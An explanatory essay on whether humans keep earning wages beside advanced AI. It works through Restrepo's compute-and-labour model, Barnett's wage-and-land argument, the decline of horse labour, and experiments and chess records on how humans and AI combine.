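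The other premise is that the world's compute is finite at any moment but grows without bound. Restrepo measures it in flops, or calculations per second. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10¹⁵ flops in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now. One estimate of the long-run potential is 10⁵⁴.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, doubt that compute will keep growing like this. The annual improvement in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. But Thompson and colleagues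 also think Restrepo's premise about AI's abilities is stronger than he needs, because AI would only have to master enough kinds of work for output to grow indefinitely.

Restrepo's model describes each kind of work with a simple equation:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the number of hours people spend on it, and Q is the compute assigned to it. Here α is the compute needed to do what a person does in an hour. If AI cannot do the work, α is infinite.

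Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth. If output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or its value must also grow without limit. His suggested examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, science and national defence. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed level, without becoming ever more valuable, while the rest of the economy grows. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

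AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people did one kind. Their working hours are limited, so each hour would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew. At some point an hour would be worth more than the compute that could replace it, and moving compute into that work would be profitable.

Supplementary work may remain entirely human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead. A job that AI has not taken over may therefore still pay poorly.

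### Why compute and labour add up

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, a worker in one of those jobs is interchangeable with a certain amount of compute. An hour of labour at a task frees α units of compute, which can go wherever they are most useful. The economy then works as if it had a single pool of resources, made up of its actual compute and the compute its workers save.

Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, output is then proportional to the size of the pool:

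Y = A × (Q + S)

Y is total output, Q is now total compute, S is the total compute workers save, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker who can do several tasks contributes most at the one with the highest α, because replacing the worker there would take the most compute.

Before AI can do the bottleneck work, compute and labour typically complement each other, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Afterwards, one can replace the other. This change gives Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" its title. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but the same loss would shrink an economy with enough compute by only a small fraction.

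The formula also determines wages. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is A multiplied by the compute that the worker saves. This is the worker's *replacement cost*, the cost of having the stronger agent do the same work. An employer will not pay more, since compute would be cheaper. If the wage were lower in a job that AI also does, employers would switch from compute to people until the wage rose.

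For supplementary work that only people do, wages stay below the replacement cost. Restrepo's slides, also titled *We Wont Be Missed*, describe the outlook for such work as stable employment without growing wages.

Newman and Smith agreed that people would have plenty of work if something limited the growth of AI. Nothing limits it in Restrepo's model, and people's work still has a positive value, because compute is scarce at every moment even if there is far more of it each year. But the model leaves out most of the costs that Newman raised. Its only inputs are labour and compute, so it does not account for materials wasted by careless workers or time spent explaining the job.

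### Why the two sides do not fully specialise

If AI did one set of tasks and people another, as Ricardo's example of England and Portugal might suggest, extra compute would soon be worth more in the tasks left to people. In Restrepo's slides, AI would make the bread and people the wine. The supply of bread would grow with compute, but the supply of wine would be limited to what people could produce, so before long a little extra compute would be worth far more in winemaking than in baking.

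Restrepo argues that this fits Ricardo's theory because it is a case of incomplete specialisation. The AI economy is the large country that makes both goods, like the hundred stronger agents that needed more checks than one weaker agent could supply.

People can still specialise in whatever work saves the most compute. Comparative advantage therefore still determines which work they do, but it no longer keeps AI out of that work.

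### A positive wage and a vanishing share

Labour's share of income is S/(Q + S). In the long run, the number of workers and the compute each one saves are fixed, so S stays the same while Q grows without bound. Labour's share therefore approaches zero, even though every worker still earns a positive wage. The rest goes to whoever owns the compute.

Restrepo compares the world's compute with estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ flops, which puts the brains of 8 billion people at between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷ flops in total. The world's compute would have to grow from 10²¹ flops by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million to match them. Labour would still receive about half of all income at that point, but at 10⁵⁴ flops labour's share would be too small to notice. These numbers are very rough, since an AI system might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the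 same job.

Restrepo's basic model contradicts Smith on whether wages keep rising. As compute becomes more plentiful, the value of one more unit falls, because compute goes to its most valuable uses first. That value levels off above zero, so wages remain positive but stop growing.

However, Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, and the result is closer to what Smith expects. Better technology makes everything in the pool more productive, including people. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and this produces enough discoveries to improve technology by 5% a year. Output then grows by about 15% a year in the long run, and by the same formula the wages of people in production grow by about 5%. Their share of income still shrinks towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not.

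Thompson and colleagues question whether constant returns are a good assumption for such a different economy. For example, scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth, and as people get richer they do not simply buy more of the same things.

### Designs and checks with many copies

The example of designs and checks can show how the weaker agent's income changes as copies of the stronger agent multiply. In an hour, the stronger agent produces 12 designs or 6 checks, and the weaker agent produces 1 design or 2 checks. Suppose there are 30 weaker agents and a growing number of copies of the stronger one, and buyers always spend half their money on designs and half on checks.

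Suppose first that the stronger agent cannot do checks at all. With 100 copies, it produces 1,200 designs an hour, while the weaker agents do 60 checks. Buyers spend the same total on designs as on checks, so one check costs as much as 20 designs, and a weaker agent that does 2 checks an hour earns enough to buy 40 designs. With 1,000 copies, it earns enough to buy 400. The weaker agent's income, measured in designs, keeps rising without limit as the stronger agent is copied.

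This depends on buyers wanting checks however high the price rises. If they would give up at most 10 designs for a check, the price would stop rising at 10. Checking would then be supplementary work in Restrepo's sense.

Suppose the stronger agent learns to do 6 checks an hour. A copy then gives up 2 designs for each check it does, so no buyer needs to give more than 2 designs for a check. The weaker agent can therefore earn at most 4 designs an hour, however many copies there are.

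| Copies of the stronger agent | Weaker agent's hourly income if copies cannot check | Weaker agent's hourly income if copies can check | All weaker agents' share of total income if copies can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 design | 1 design | 100% |
| 5 | 2 designs | 2 designs | 50% |
| 10 | 4 designs | 4 designs | 50% |
| 100 | 40 designs | 4 designs | 9% |
| 1,000 | 400 designs | 4 designs | 1% |

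With 10 copies or fewer, the weaker agents do all the checks because designing is a better use of the stronger agent's time, as in Smith's example of the doctor. Whether the stronger agent can check therefore makes no difference. With more than 10 copies, the stronger agent does some checks itself, and its own trade-off between designing and checking determines the price.

An hour of checking by a weaker agent saves a copy of the stronger agent 20 minutes, so 30 weaker agents add as much to output as 10 more copies would. With 100 copies, the economy produces as much as 110 copies could alone, and with 1,000 copies it produces as much as 1,010 could. The weaker agents' contribution stays the same as copies are added, but it becomes a smaller share of total output.

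The table also shows why it matters when the stronger agent learns to check. Restrepo distinguishes between a transition limited mainly by compute and one limited mainly by AI's abilities. If the stronger agent can already check when there are only a few copies of it, the weaker agent's income rises smoothly to 4 designs an hour and stays there. If it learns to check only when there are 100 copies, the weaker agent's income drops suddenly from 40 designs an hour to 4.

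Measuring this loss in designs exaggerates it, because checks become cheaper relative to designs. A weaker agent that spends half its income on each could previously buy 20 designs and 1 check with an hour's work. It can now buy only 2 designs, but still 1 check.

Smith describes a similar drop in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, wages hold up while there are still tasks that only people can do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, wages fall abruptly, though not to zero.

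Even after the drop, the weaker agent earns 4 designs an hour, compared with 1 if the stronger agent had never existed. Restrepo proves more generally that workers as a group earn at least as much in the AI economy as they did before AI, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. The proof concerns total wages, so some workers may lose. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If land were scarce too, for example, a zone without AI would have to compete for it.

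Thompson and colleagues object that today's workers already live in a partly automated economy, and that full automation might leave them worse off than they are now. A weaker agent used to 40 designs an hour could drop below that and still earn more than its ancestors did, which would be little comfort to it.

The ceiling of 4 designs doesn't change if the stronger agent becomes faster at both tasks by the same factor, but it falls if that agent improves only at checking, as it did when the weaker agent had a hundred stronger partners.

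### When compute becomes cheaper

Further copying can still change the weaker agent's money wage. Suppose an hour of the stronger agent's compute costs $24, and competition between its owners keeps prices down to that cost. A design then costs $2 and a check $4, so the weaker agent earns $8 an hour. If more chip factories bring the cost of compute down to $6 an hour, a design costs 50 cents and a check $1, and the weaker agent earns $2 an hour, which still buys 4 designs.

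Replacement cost can be high at present. Thompson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

Some companies have since found that they spend more on compute than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that compute cost far more than the employees on his team (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). This is weak evidence of what it would cost to replace any one of them, since a team that buys that much compute may also be doing far more work. But it does show that compute is expensive enough for companies to think about where to use it. Uber limited each employee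 to $1,500 of AI use a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

These prices can also fall quickly. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of AI chips after several years of seemingly insatiable demand.

In the designs-and-checks example, capping the number of copies would not raise the weaker agent's income counted in designs. With only 5 copies, the weaker agent would earn 2 designs an hour instead of 4. The case for limiting data centres therefore depends on the possibility, which the example leaves out, that copies use up energy and land the weaker agent needs.

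Once the stronger agent has learned to check, the weaker agent can earn no more per hour than the 4 designs the stronger agent would give up to do the same checking. Whether that covers the weaker agent's upkeep depends on the price of designs. If its upkeep is $3 for every hour it works, it can get by when designs sell for $2 each, which gives it up to $8 an hour. If the price falls to $0.50, it earns at most $2 an hour, which is too little unless the price of what it needs falls too.

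## Upkeep: whether a role pays enough to sustain the agent

A role sustains an agent only if the agent earns enough to cover its upkeep. Once copies of the stronger agent can do the same work, the weaker agent can earn no more than it would cost to replace it, and that amount can fall below its upkeep.

### Barnett's wage formula

In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that advanced AI could push wages too low for a person to buy enough food. He accepts that people would still have a comparative advantage at something and could find work.

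He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. As in Restrepo's model, the wage is what one more worker would add to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the wage falls as labour grows. Barnett counts an AI system that can do any job as labour. (An AI system that people needed to operate would count as capital, and more of it would raise wages.)

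Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten before anyone builds more factories and roads, the wage falls to 40% of its earlier level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be very hard. But AI could also help build factories and railways. If capital grows tenfold as well, the wage returns to its earlier level.

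Land is harder to expand. Barnett adds it to the formula as W, with exponent c, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, output grows about 500-fold but the wage falls by half. If they grow a millionfold, the wage falls to a quarter of its original level. More generally, when labour and capital both grow by a factor of s, technology must improve by a factor of s^c to keep the wage from falling.

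Barnett thinks that technology could improve this fast for many years. Since the Industrial Revolution, innovation has outpaced population growth and raised wages, and AI systems that do research could speed up innovation. But he argues that this pace cannot continue forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI systems lowers the wage.

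The AI's upkeep determines how far the wage then falls. In an economy with only human workers, a wage too low to live on would cause deaths, and the resulting shortage of labour would push the wage back up. If AI systems can do all the same work, their owners can keep adding more until the wage barely covers the cost of the energy they use. Barnett expects that wage to be less than a person needs to survive, because an AI system that does not tire or lose concentration could produce more from the same energy.

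He puts the chance that wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period when people do not trust AI to govern or manage.

The formula only weakly supports the dates. A limit that technology must reach within the next 30,000 years may not matter by 2125, and Barnett does not estimate the size of c. Restrepo's model, in which wages level off instead of falling, differs mainly in leaving out land, which amounts to setting c to zero.

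### A constant wage that buys less food

The designs-and-checks example can include land. Suppose a weaker agent works 2,000 hours a year and earns 4 designs an hour, the most it can get once copies of the stronger agent can do the checks. Its yearly wage is 8,000 designs. Growing its food for a year takes one acre, and the only cost is rent.

The same acre could hold the chips and solar panels for one copy of the stronger agent, which would produce 96,000 designs a year. If this equipment costs the equivalent of 95,000 designs a year, a data-centre owner can pay up to 1,000 designs a year in rent. A farmer has to match that rent to keep the acre.

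| Yearly cost of the copy's equipment | Most a data centre can pay for the acre | Weaker agent's yearly wage | Years of food the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95,000 designs | 1,000 designs | 8,000 designs | 8 |
| 92,000 designs | 4,000 designs | 8,000 designs | 2 |
| 88,000 designs | 8,000 designs | 8,000 designs | 1 |
| 80,000 designs | 16,000 designs | 8,000 designs | ½ |

The weaker agent does the same work for the same wage in every row. By the last row, it can afford only half the food it needs, because cheaper equipment has made the land more valuable to data centres. If better farming doubled the yield per acre, the weaker agent could afford a full year's food until the rent doubled again.

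Rents rise this far only if data centres need more land than is available elsewhere. If they could operate in deserts or float at sea, food might stay cheap however many copies there were.

### Whether people and AI need the same resources

Smith acknowledges this danger. His argument relies on compute being limited, and people do not need compute, but people and AI both need energy. If AI's owners could always turn more energy into more compute, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He mentions two partial precedents. Large farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

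Smith and Barnett agree that whether people can live on their wages depends on what mainly limits AI. If the main limit is something people do not need, such as chip factories, wages can stay high. If it is land or energy, AI can make food too expensive for people who live on their wages. Smith thinks chip factories may remain the main limit, while Barnett expects land and energy to matter most in the long run.

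Ecologists ask a similar question when they measure how much two species' niches overlap, because a much weaker species can persist if it needs different things from its rival. In a market, however, the stronger agent takes a shared resource by paying more for it, which benefits the resource's owner. A weaker agent that owned its acre could keep feeding itself however high rents rose.

For now, people and AI compete mainly for electricity. Smith reports in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, that data centres use more than 7% of American electricity and that their share is growing quickly. He considers their water use a much smaller problem. In *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI*, from February 2026, he warns that AI companies will also try to outbid farmers and housebuilders for land. One reader objected that data centres occupy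 a tiny part of the available land. The objection is fair today, but Smith's warning is a forecast that depends on data centres continuing to grow exponentially.

In the February post, Smith opposes a ban on new data centres and suggests using zoning and land-use rules to reserve some land and other resources for food, housing and household electricity. In the example, a rule that kept the acre for farming would hold down its rent, so the weaker agent could eat no matter how cheap the copies' equipment became. The economy would lose the designs that a copy on that acre could have made.

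New York and Texas paused data centre construction in 2026. Smith still thought limits made sense in the long run, but warned that widespread bans would remove the main source of American economic growth and put many people out of work.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

For most of the nineteenth century, machines took over some of horses' work without reducing the number of horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one by 1833, after the railway opened. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

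The internal combustion engine could make those short journeys too. According to a passage quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and was under 2 million by 1924. There was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, the passage adds, but it "did not pay for their feed".

In the United States, feed became much cheaper as tractors replaced horses, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Tractors ran on fuel and freed land that had grown feed, whereas AI in Barnett's scenario competes for land and makes food more expensive. According to Olmstead and Rhode, American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and the larger harvests probably lowered crop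 prices, including the price of feed.

Horses also needed stables, veterinary care and people's time, and these costs did not fall in the same way. Farm workers spent 792 million hours caring for horses in 1944. Csorba counts 12.6 million horses and mules on farms that year, so each animal took roughly 60 hours of care. Smith also thinks horses lost out mainly because they needed people's time and city land for stables, and less because they needed food.

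A horse needed this care even when it had no work. White notes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008) that ploughing took about 60% of the power needed for a year's wheat crop. Farmers often had to keep one or two extra horses just for the ploughing season. A tractor cost little to keep when idle, so it could replace those extra horses even before it could do all the other work that horses did.

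### How people differ from horses

The economist Wassily Leontief often compared workers with horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that the harvest per horse rose as tractors replaced horses, which made horses look more productive just as they were becoming a worse bargain. He saw the same problem in figures for output per worker. A million long-distance telephone calls had needed several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier but only a few dozen by 1979, and calls per operator would become infinite once no operators were left.

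Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief's 1982 argument that the past was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were beginning to replace the human nervous system as well as muscle. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses had.

American unemployment rose above 10% in 1982 but has generally been far lower since, and typical wages have not fallen after inflation. Leontief was wrong about the decades that followed, but computers then could not do most human jobs, so we cannot tell from those decades what happens when machines can do all of them. Evidence on current AI is mixed. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) cites payroll data in which early-career employment has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI.

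Leontief thought that people could avoid the fate of horses because they can reason and vote. He wanted the government to shorten the working week and support family incomes. American factory workers had cut their average week from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while their pay rose, but the week had hardly changed since. A shorter week shares out the available work, but if an hour's pay no longer covers an hour's upkeep, income support has to cover the shortfall. In the last row of the food example, the weaker agent would need a payment of 8,000 designs a year on top of a wage of the same amount.

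People can also earn income from things they own, including AI systems. Suppose the 30 weaker agents in the earlier example jointly own 10 of the 1,000 copies of the stronger agent. Before running costs, those copies produce 120 designs an hour, or 4 for each weaker agent, as much as each earns by working. If the number of copies rose to 10,000 and the weaker agents still owned 1% of them, each agent's income from ownership would rise to 40 designs an hour while the wage stayed at 4. Owning land offers similar protection. In Barnett's formula with land, the thousandfold expansion that halves the wage raises rents about 500-fold.

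Smith proposes that the US government buy stakes across the whole stock market and in large private companies such as OpenAI, and share the profits with the public. Alaska already pays its residents dividends from a fund built on oil revenue. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends helping wage earners become owners. It quotes Abraham Lincoln's 1859 description of a penniless beginner who works for wages, saves, and buys tools or land. That route requires wages high enough to save from, so people would need to acquire assets before their wages fell, or receive them from someone else.

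Retraining helps if AI does some jobs much better than people and others only slightly better. But it will not be enough if even the best-paid job open to a person does not cover their upkeep.

Barnett is broadly optimistic about people's welfare because he expects investments, welfare payments and charity to replace lost wages. But he says people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and their wages would then be too low to live on.

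### What keeps an AI model running

An AI model stays in service only while someone pays for the hardware and energy it uses. Much of this cost is the same however many people use the model, because its weights must stay loaded in the memory of running chips for it to answer promptly.

Suppose an older model occupies eight chips that cost $2 an hour each. It costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, even if nobody uses it. If users pay one cent per answer, it has to supply 1,600 answers an hour to cover its upkeep. But if a newer model could bring in $20 an hour on the same chips, the company would earn more by switching unless the older model supplied at least 2,000 answers an hour.

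When OpenAI withdrew the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, 0.1% of daily users still used it. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that share could have been hundreds of thousands of people. This figure isn't enough to tell whether the model was losing money. A company may retire a model that covers its own costs because the chips and the engineers' time are worth more elsewhere.

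Two models from the same company usually run on the same kinds of chips, so they compete for resources much more directly than a person and an AI system do. An older model can stay in use if it needs fewer chips than a newer one for each dollar it earns, or if its owner supports it with other income.

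## When adding a weaker partner improves joint work

The calculations of wages and upkeep assume that a weaker agent's work adds at least a little to total output. But when two agents work on the same product, the weaker one can make the result worse. Explanations and corrections take time, and delays and mistakes do further harm.

In the designs-and-checks example, each check the stronger agent hands to the weaker one adds 1½ designs to their joint output. Suppose that in one drawing out of 20 the weaker agent misses an error the stronger one would have caught, and each missed error ruins parts worth 40 designs. The missed errors then destroy the equivalent of 2 designs per check on average. Together, the two agents lose half a design on every check they trade, so no rate of exchange could benefit both.

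The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a company would more likely pay to keep a moody seven-year-old out of its office than give him work, because he would only mess things up. Comparative advantage might suggest that the office could always find something for him to do. If the law let the child start his own company, the business would never get beyond a lemonade stand, because he would be competing with far more capable adults. Byrnes expects all human workers to be in this position beside advanced AI.

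The example depends partly on how people organise the work. Seven-year-olds did earn wages in early cotton mills, where each child did one simple job under an overseer. An office has fewer jobs that a manager can separate from the rest and check at a glance.

People sometimes argue that advanced AI would not trade with us because we do not trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

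AI systems can talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not stop them from trading with us. But Grace accepts that people may eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer people, since ants can do some things that people cannot. Newman pointed out that communication also has to be quick enough to be worth a very fast AI system's time.

### One weak link in a chain

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings, a type of seal, failed after a launch in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models work in which a mistake at any step can spoil the whole product. Leaving out machinery, the expected value of a product with *n* steps is

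value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

V is the value of a perfect product, and each q is the share of that value that survives one worker's step, on average.

Suppose a perfect product is worth $1,000 and takes ten steps, each done by a different worker. If every worker has a q of 0.99, the average product is worth $904. If one of them has a q of 0.6, the average falls to $548. If materials cost $650 per product, the firm would then lose money even if the weaker worker worked for free. Kremer notes that the wage a firm could offer such a badly matched worker "might even be negative".

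In the model, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, so hiring more weak workers does not solve the problem. The careful firm loses $356 per product if it replaces a worker with a q of 0.99 with one whose q is 0.6. A firm whose other nine workers all have a q of 0.8 would lose only $52 from the same change. Careful firms therefore offer the most for careful workers, and people of similar skill end up working together. Weaker workers can still form their own firms, but ten workers with a q of 0.6 would make products worth $6 on average.

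A weaker partner can be useful in the early steps of a job, when a mistake wastes less work than it would near the end. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. If the result was acceptable, Rembrandt added the face and hands. By that stage, a mistake could ruin weeks of work.

For example, suppose an item is worth $100 after an early stage and $1,000 after the last, and each stage has one worker handling one item. If the 0.99 worker is at the early stage and the 0.6 worker is at the last, the two items are worth a total of $699 on average. If the workers swap places, the average total is $1,050. Swapping helps only if someone can spot a spoiled item before others spend more effort on it. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in teams of AI models, a made-up fact or a wrong command can spread through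 several rounds of work and become hard to trace.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply the model to people working with machines. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest and can do them better. Whether automating one task is worthwhile therefore depends on which others the machine already does.

Comparative advantage can also be a poor guide to who should do each step when an AI system can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain, as in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). If a person is slightly better at the middle step of three, the improvement may not justify passing the work to them and back. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring one.

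### When different mistakes help

A weaker partner can be more useful when both agents answer the same question and someone combines their answers. The combined answer can be better than either one alone if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when this happens. For yes-or-no questions and two judges with equally noisy judgements, their formula amounts to

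z = √[(z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two judges' accuracies, converted to a scale on which 50% is 0, 80% is 0.84 and 90% is 1.28. The correlation ρ measures how much the judges' confidence rises and falls together for reasons other than which answer is right. The result, z, is the pair's accuracy on the same scale, assuming the best possible weighting of their confidence.

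Suppose the stronger judge is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 87%, with a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives √[(1.28² + 1.13² − 2 × 0.4 × 1.28 × 1.13) / 0.84], or about 1.45, which corresponds to 92.6% accuracy. The table compares this result with those for other partners of the same stronger judge.

| Partner's accuracy | Correlation with the stronger judge | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
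| 90% | 0.7 | 91.8% |
| 87% | 0.7 | 90.7% |
| 87% | 0.4 | 92.6% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 90.8% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 90.0% |
| 80% | 0 | 93.7% |

No partner in the table lowers the pair's accuracy below 90%, because ideal weighting gives no weight to an opinion that does not help. But if a second strong judge is available, the weaker partner is the better choice only if it adds more than that judge would. In the table, a second judge with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7 brings the pair to 91.8%. A partner with a correlation of 0.4 must be at least 84% accurate to do better. If its correlation were zero, an accuracy of just over 70% would be enough.

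A copy that always gave the same answers as the original would have a correlation of 1 with it and add nothing. The owner of an AI system can avoid this by training a second system differently or by adding randomness to each copy's answers.

Steyvers and colleagues tested their theory on 4,800 distorted photographs. People made 28,997 attempts to place a photograph in one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or oven, and rated their confidence each time. Five types of image-recognition program sorted the same photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs.

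A person and a program often did better together than two people or two programs, even when one partner was less accurate than the other. The improvement appeared only when the difference in accuracy fell within what the researchers call a "relatively narrow band". AlexNet, the weakest program, sometimes helped a person less than a second person did. A statistical model combined all the judgements, so nobody in the experiment had to decide when to trust their partner.

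### People who work with AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

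When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

One of the experiments produced both outcomes with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and people and the AI together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People were 81% accurate with pictures of birds, and together with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis did not test it directly.

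The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22, but with a very wide margin of error. The results are therefore better evidence about people supervising AI than about a division of labour like Ricardo's.

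In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. They reanalysed all 74 papers behind the earlier result and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback.

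When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the combination outperformed the better partner by 0.3 standard deviations, though the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When they received explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the pattern.

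In three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had information that helped them recognise that it performed better. Following the AI would reduce the harm people do by overruling it, but someone who always followed it would contribute nothing. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should take part at all in such cases, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

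### Chess teams

Chess offers a longer record of how a human partner's contribution changes as computers improve. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov's superior calculation gave him less of an advantage when both players had computers to calculate for them. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of this kind of chess, León then held a tournament every year from 1999 to 2002. Viswanathan Anand won the first three and Vladimir Kramnik the last.

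"Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

It is harder to tell how much the people added to the computers' play. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used the chess program Rybka 3 to analyse games from freestyle tournaments and from tournaments between unaided computers. Using one program puts both kinds of game on the same scale, but the time limits differed, and a program may give higher ratings to moves that resemble its own.

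Another test is whether a person and a weaker program can together beat a stronger program. The grandmaster Naroditsky describes such a test in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* and takes for granted that even the world champion would have no chance alone. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, used an older version of Rybka in two games against the stronger program Stockfish, drawing one and losing the other. Two games are too few to measure the difference, but his help did not make up for Rybka's weakness.

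Entrants in a 2014 freestyle chess event could choose in each round whether to take part in the play or leave the game to a program. In 2017 an unaided program, Zor, won a freestyle tournament that also included human–computer teams. People probably still made different mistakes from computers, but the gap in strength had become too large for this difference to help much.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

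In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a varied group of problem-solvers could outperform a group of the best individual ones. Their simulation placed 2,000 random values around a circle, and each agent searched for the highest. Each agent was defined by a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. An agent with the list 12, 4 and 13 would look 12 places ahead, then 4, then 13, and move whenever it found a higher value. It stopped when none of the three steps found one.

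In a model with 6,840 possible agents, ten chosen at random did better together than the ten with the best individual results. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains that each agent in a group starts from the best solution the previous one found.

The best agents tended to be alike. In a repeat of the simulation, three of the top ten used the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, so they were likely to get stuck in similar places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many misleading partial solutions and agents can search it in many ways.

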